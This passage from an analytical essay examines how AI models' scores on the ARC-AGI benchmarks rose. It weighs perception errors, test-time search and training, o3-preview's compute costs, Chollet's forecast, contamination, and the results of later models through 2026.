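Wang and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles. It failed on 44, and they attribute 39 of those failures to perception. However, they classify each failure by the first step that went wrong, so a misread grid counts as a perception error even if the model would also have failed at the reasoning. With the descriptions added, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and GPT-4o solved only seven more puzzles. Perception was a real obstacle, but on many puzzles reasoning was an obstacle too.

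The study did not use ARC-AGI-1, and it gave its models pictures, whereas the prompt behind GPT-4o's 5% gave the grids as lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues point out that people also find the puzzles much harder in that form. It is therefore plausible that GPT-4o lost points because it had trouble reading the grids, but the experiments don't show how many.

### Networks without language pretraining

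If test-time methods uncover ability that pretraining created, a network with no such pretraining should do badly. Several such networks have done well.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on the public evaluation set. The model keeps a draft answer and a hidden working state, and revises both up to 16 times. It was trained only on ARC puzzles, but these included the examples (though not the test answers) from the evaluation puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) studied a version released by ARC Prize. Each puzzle has an identifying label that the network learns in training, and replacing these labels reduced accuracy from 40% to zero. This version therefore cannot solve a new puzzle without first training on it. Voting over 1,000 altered copies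 of each puzzle contributed 10.75 percentage points of the 40%, while revisions after the first added little.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, removed that advance exposure and trained the network on each evaluation puzzle separately. Its best score was 19.63% from random weights and 37.50% after pretraining on the 400 public training puzzles. This pretraining used only ARC puzzles and no text. They ran the same comparison on an 18-million-parameter network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025), which treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. That network scored 35.50% without pretraining and 40.00% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

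In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) used even less data for CompressARC, the 76,000-parameter network that scored 20%. They did not use even the ARC training puzzles.

These results weaken the case that gains from test-time training reveal hidden ability in language models. The image network, with extra RE-ARC examples, scored 54.5% in its original form, so Akyürek and colleagues' 47.1% looks less like a product of language pretraining. Language pretraining may still help, since the ARChitects also used RE-ARC and reached 71.6%, but their model had over 400 times as many parameters and they searched for answers differently. The objection applies less to Greenblatt's result, because he did not train GPT-4o on ARC and because writing a Python program from a prompt requires knowledge that these small networks lack.

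### Whose ability is it?

Chollet regards the higher scores as support for his view. In remarks quoted in a comment on Greenblatt's post, he says that generating many programs and checking each by running it is program synthesis, with the language model providing intuition about where to look. He had recommended this combination for ARC years earlier. Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training similarly, as recombining procedures already stored in the weights. On this reading, models lacked the ability to adapt during the test, and researchers raised the scores by adding it.

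The 11% limit that Chollet and colleagues give for frozen models predicting grids looks too low even for the private set, where Li and colleagues report 18% for a transduction model without test-time training. That model was trained on many synthetic puzzles, and its score is still far below the ARChitects' 53.5%, so adaptation clearly helps.

Greenblatt objects to the label, arguing that if any system that runs Python counts as a hybrid of neural network and symbolic program, the claim that such hybrids are necessary isn't very interesting. A commenter replied that the claim still has content, because it would be false if a model scored highly by outputting grids directly.

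Both sides accept the scores and disagree mainly about whether search around a model counts as the model's ability. If a model writes a correct program with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct program in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* = 1/2,000, a single attempt almost always fails, but 8,000 attempts have a 98% chance of including a correct program. Checking each program against the task's examples will usually identify a correct one.

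Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so by his standard a model that needs thousands of attempts at a puzzle is doing badly. That seems right as a judgement of GPT-4o's intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether pretraining had made models any better at new puzzles. Raising *q* from practically nothing to 1/2,000 would be real improvement at new puzzles, and a single direct answer could hardly detect it. Greenblatt ran his experiment only on GPT-4o, so it can't show how much of this improvement came from scale. Running the same search on GPT-3 and GPT-4 would be a much better test.

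## What OpenAI's o3 results showed

The higher scores described so far came from outside researchers, who added search or extra training to finished models. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize reported that o3 had solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles with moderate computation and 87.5% with much more. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so ARC Prize now calls the December version o3-preview.

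### The December 2024 test

OpenAI chose two levels of compute for the test. At the lower level, o3-preview made 6 separate attempts, or samples, at each puzzle. At the higher level it made 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100 puzzles) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set (400 puzzles) | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
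| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, because o3-preview never had a public price. ARC Prize put them at $20 and $3,400 per puzzle, and later recalculated them using the price of a related model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

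A 172-fold increase in compute is log₂ 172 ≈ 7.4 doublings. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points, so each doubling added about 11.8/7.4 ≈ 1.6 points on average. That slope comes from only two measurements, and a score has less room to rise as it nears 100%. The failure rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, so 172 times the compute cut failures roughly in half.

Greenblatt had also found a steady gain with GPT-4o, about three points per doubling from a lower start. ARC Prize pointed out, when writing about o3's predecessor o1, that any brute-force search can produce a similar curve. The curve's shape is therefore poor evidence about how o3 works.

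On the public set, even the 6-sample score was well above the 60% that online workers in LeGris and colleagues' study averaged within two attempts. But o3-preview still failed about 9% of those puzzles with 1,024 samples, and Chollet describes the failures as straightforward for people. He also says that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then solve 81% of the private set. Existing programs could evidently solve most of the private puzzles between them, but o3-preview was new in solving so many as a single model.

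### Between GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and it scored 18% on the semi-private set. Such a model writes a chain of thought, a run of intermediate steps in ordinary text, before it gives its answer. In early 2025, ARC Prize compared the full o1 at three settings with two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model | Semi-private score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
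|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

The test had only 100 puzzles, so o1-preview's 18% is not clearly different from the 14% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored by answering directly. The scores for o1 on the medium and high settings are more convincing, and they come from the same model that scored 20.5% with less time to think.

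A rough calculation suggests that thinking time alone doesn't account for o3-preview's lead. Going from 7,000 to 22,000 tokens raised o1's score by 14.5 points, or about 9 per doubling. Each of o3-preview's samples averaged about 56,000 tokens, which is another 1.35 doublings. At the same rate, o1 would have reached about 47%. Drawing six samples instead of one might add another four points, if the gain of 1.6 points per doubling of samples holds for such small numbers. That leaves around 25 points of o3-preview's 75.7% unexplained.

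The true remainder is probably larger, since o1 gained less from its second increase in thinking time than from its first, and ARC Prize notes that reasoning models' scores typically level off as thinking time grows. o3-preview itself must have been better in some way, and the possible explanations are its reasoning training, its base model and its exposure to ARC puzzles.

### Search, or a language model with more training

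Chollet credited o3's gains to its architecture, though he could only guess at the details. In ARC Prize's December post, he suggests that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, perhaps much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a game, with a second model judging which ones look promising. He thinks of each chain of thought as a program in ordinary language that the model writes for the puzzle and then carries out. This would let o3 combine stored procedures into new ones, an ability he thinks earlier models lacked.

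According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the o-series models were still "just" large language models, further trained with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the reasoning behind correct answers is made more likely. McAleese credited o3's lead over o1 to more of this training. Epoch AI estimates, from a graph OpenAI showed at a launch event, that the final version of o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 for reinforcement learning.

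The token counts fit McAleese's description better than Chollet's. Chollet argues that o3 needs tens of millions of tokens per puzzle because its search has to explore an enormous number of paths and backtrack from many of them. But at the higher setting, o3 used 57 million tokens for 1,024 samples, or about 56,000 per sample. At the lower setting, it used 335,000 tokens for 6 samples, which is also about 56,000 per sample. The higher setting made more attempts of the same average length, so its larger total isn't evidence of a deeper search. The model may well have backtracked within an attempt, and choosing among 1,024 attempts is itself a simple form of search, but both require only a language model that reasons in text and some way of picking an answer.

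Chollet also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled. That may have been true of o3, but not all reasoning models need such examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without them, and it scored within two points of R1, which was trained with them. However, R1-Zero's score of 14% is weak evidence for the power of reinforcement learning, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the same.

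If McAleese is right, o3 was still a language model and differed mainly in its training, so "architecture" is a misleading word for what changed. Chollet's claim that nobody could have reached these scores by applying more compute to GPT-4 holds either way, and neither he nor McAleese attributes o3's gains to a bigger pretraining run. Even Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o had reached only 43% on the semi-private set.

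### How much came from the base model

Reinforcement learning can reward only reasoning that a model already produces some of the time. Even a success rate too low to show in direct answers would provide some successful reasoning to reinforce. A stronger base model could therefore have contributed a lot to o3's score even though GPT-4o scored only 5%. Chollet and colleagues' later view that reasoning depends on the underlying model's knowledge supports this possibility.

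Measuring this contribution would require giving several base models of different sizes the same reasoning training and testing them with the same thinking time. No such experiment on o3 appears to be public, and OpenAI did not say at the launch whether o3 had a new base model.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and reasoning training. R1 and o1 on its low setting used about the same number of tokens and scored 15.8% and 20.5%, but they differ in both base model and reasoning training, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The o3 result therefore shows that pretraining plus reasoning training can score far higher than GPT-4o's direct answers, but not how much each contributed.

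### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easy puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant to introduce solvers to the format and the core knowledge they need. OpenAI staff added that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the final model had no further tuning for ARC. But ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so the effect of the training is unknown.

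Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score. The semi-private puzzles were unpublished, and o3-preview scored 7 points higher on the public evaluation set than on the semi-private set when using 6 samples, and 4 points higher when using 1,024. Both gaps are below the ten points that ARC Prize treats as a sign of overfitting.

A more plausible worry is that o3 learned the format and the kinds of rules that puzzle designers like from its training. But with such training, Li and colleagues' small model scored only 18% on the private set without test-time training. A much larger model might gain more from it, but 18% is far below o3's 75.7%.

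The released o3 provides a better check because OpenAI said it had not directly trained this model on ARC-AGI, although the puzzles are public, so some indirect exposure was likely. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. It answered 93 of the 100 puzzles on medium, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. On high, it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, but ARC Prize warns against using that figure because the puzzles it answered were probably the easier ones.

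Removing the ARC puzzles from training may not be the only reason the score fell from 75.7% to 53%. The released o3 also had less compute available, could take images as input, and had extra tuning for chat and other products, any of which might have lowered its score. The comparison with GPT-4o is more useful. The released o3, a reasoning model without deliberate ARC training, scored about ten times as high, so most of the puzzles it solved were out of reach for direct answers. Training on the benchmark cannot easily explain the difference between the two scores.

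Contamination became harder to rule out in later models. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe what they call knowledge overfitting. A hidden test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a reasoning model trained on plenty of public material may need to adapt only slightly. It can then score highly even if it is much worse at unfamiliar kinds of problems.

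They assert that this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their main evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour scheme without being prompted. This does little to explain the model's score, since knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule.

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, keeps the grid format but uses more complex rules. Each puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary people. Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles even with high compute. The released version scored 2.9% on its medium setting, and ARC Prize later recorded 6.5% on high. These low scores are consistent with the idea that o3 could adapt only to problems fairly close to what it had learned, but also with the simpler explanation that it failed on puzzles that required long chains of steps.

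### Chollet's forecast

In June 2024, Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one did, he said, people should look at how it did so, because he thought a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorisation.

Six months later, o3-preview scored 87.5% on the semi-private set. The forecast was wrong if o3-preview counts as a language model, as McAleese's description implies. Chollet can reply that he was talking about models that fetch stored procedures, and that o3 was a different kind of system. Pure language models stayed far below 80% in 2024. The released o3 scored 53%, the highest of any publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested by late April 2025.

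That defence means the forecast could hardly have failed, because any language model that passed the test would no longer count as one. It's fairer to say that Chollet was right about direct answers but wrong about how soon developers would get past them. His warning about memorisation also doesn't obviously apply, since the only ARC training OpenAI disclosed was on 300 puzzles, far fewer than millions.

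### Scores since o3

By July 2026, leading reasoning models scored so close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1 that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the semi-private set. On its highest setting, the model failed 5 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, compared with about 34 for o3-preview at high compute.

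Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have also risen sharply. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on its semi-private set about 16 months after the benchmark's release. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the competition results that ARC Prize published on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the private set with programs that run offline, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, up from the previous year's best of 24.03%. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so small networks without large-scale pretraining can solve a substantial share of these puzzles too.

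Neither result rules out knowledge overfitting, because ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 better tests whether models can handle unfamiliar tasks, since its games come without instructions or stated goals. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on its semi-private set was 0.51% when it launched in March 2026. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. By December, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Developers could have trained these later models on the public games, but familiarity with the old grids can't easily explain such fast progress in a new format.

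The method of testing still affects scores greatly. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for preserving its reasoning. OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes that gain to letting the model keep its past reasoning and compress long histories.

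Zeng and colleagues went further. Their program has the model write each game's rules as code, check the code against what happens, and use it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 scored 13.33% on the public games in the official test and 95.35% with this program. When a game went badly, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which inflates the total somewhat. Even so, most of the gap must come from how they used the model. A low score in one set-up is still a risky guide to ability in 2026, as it was for GPT-4o.
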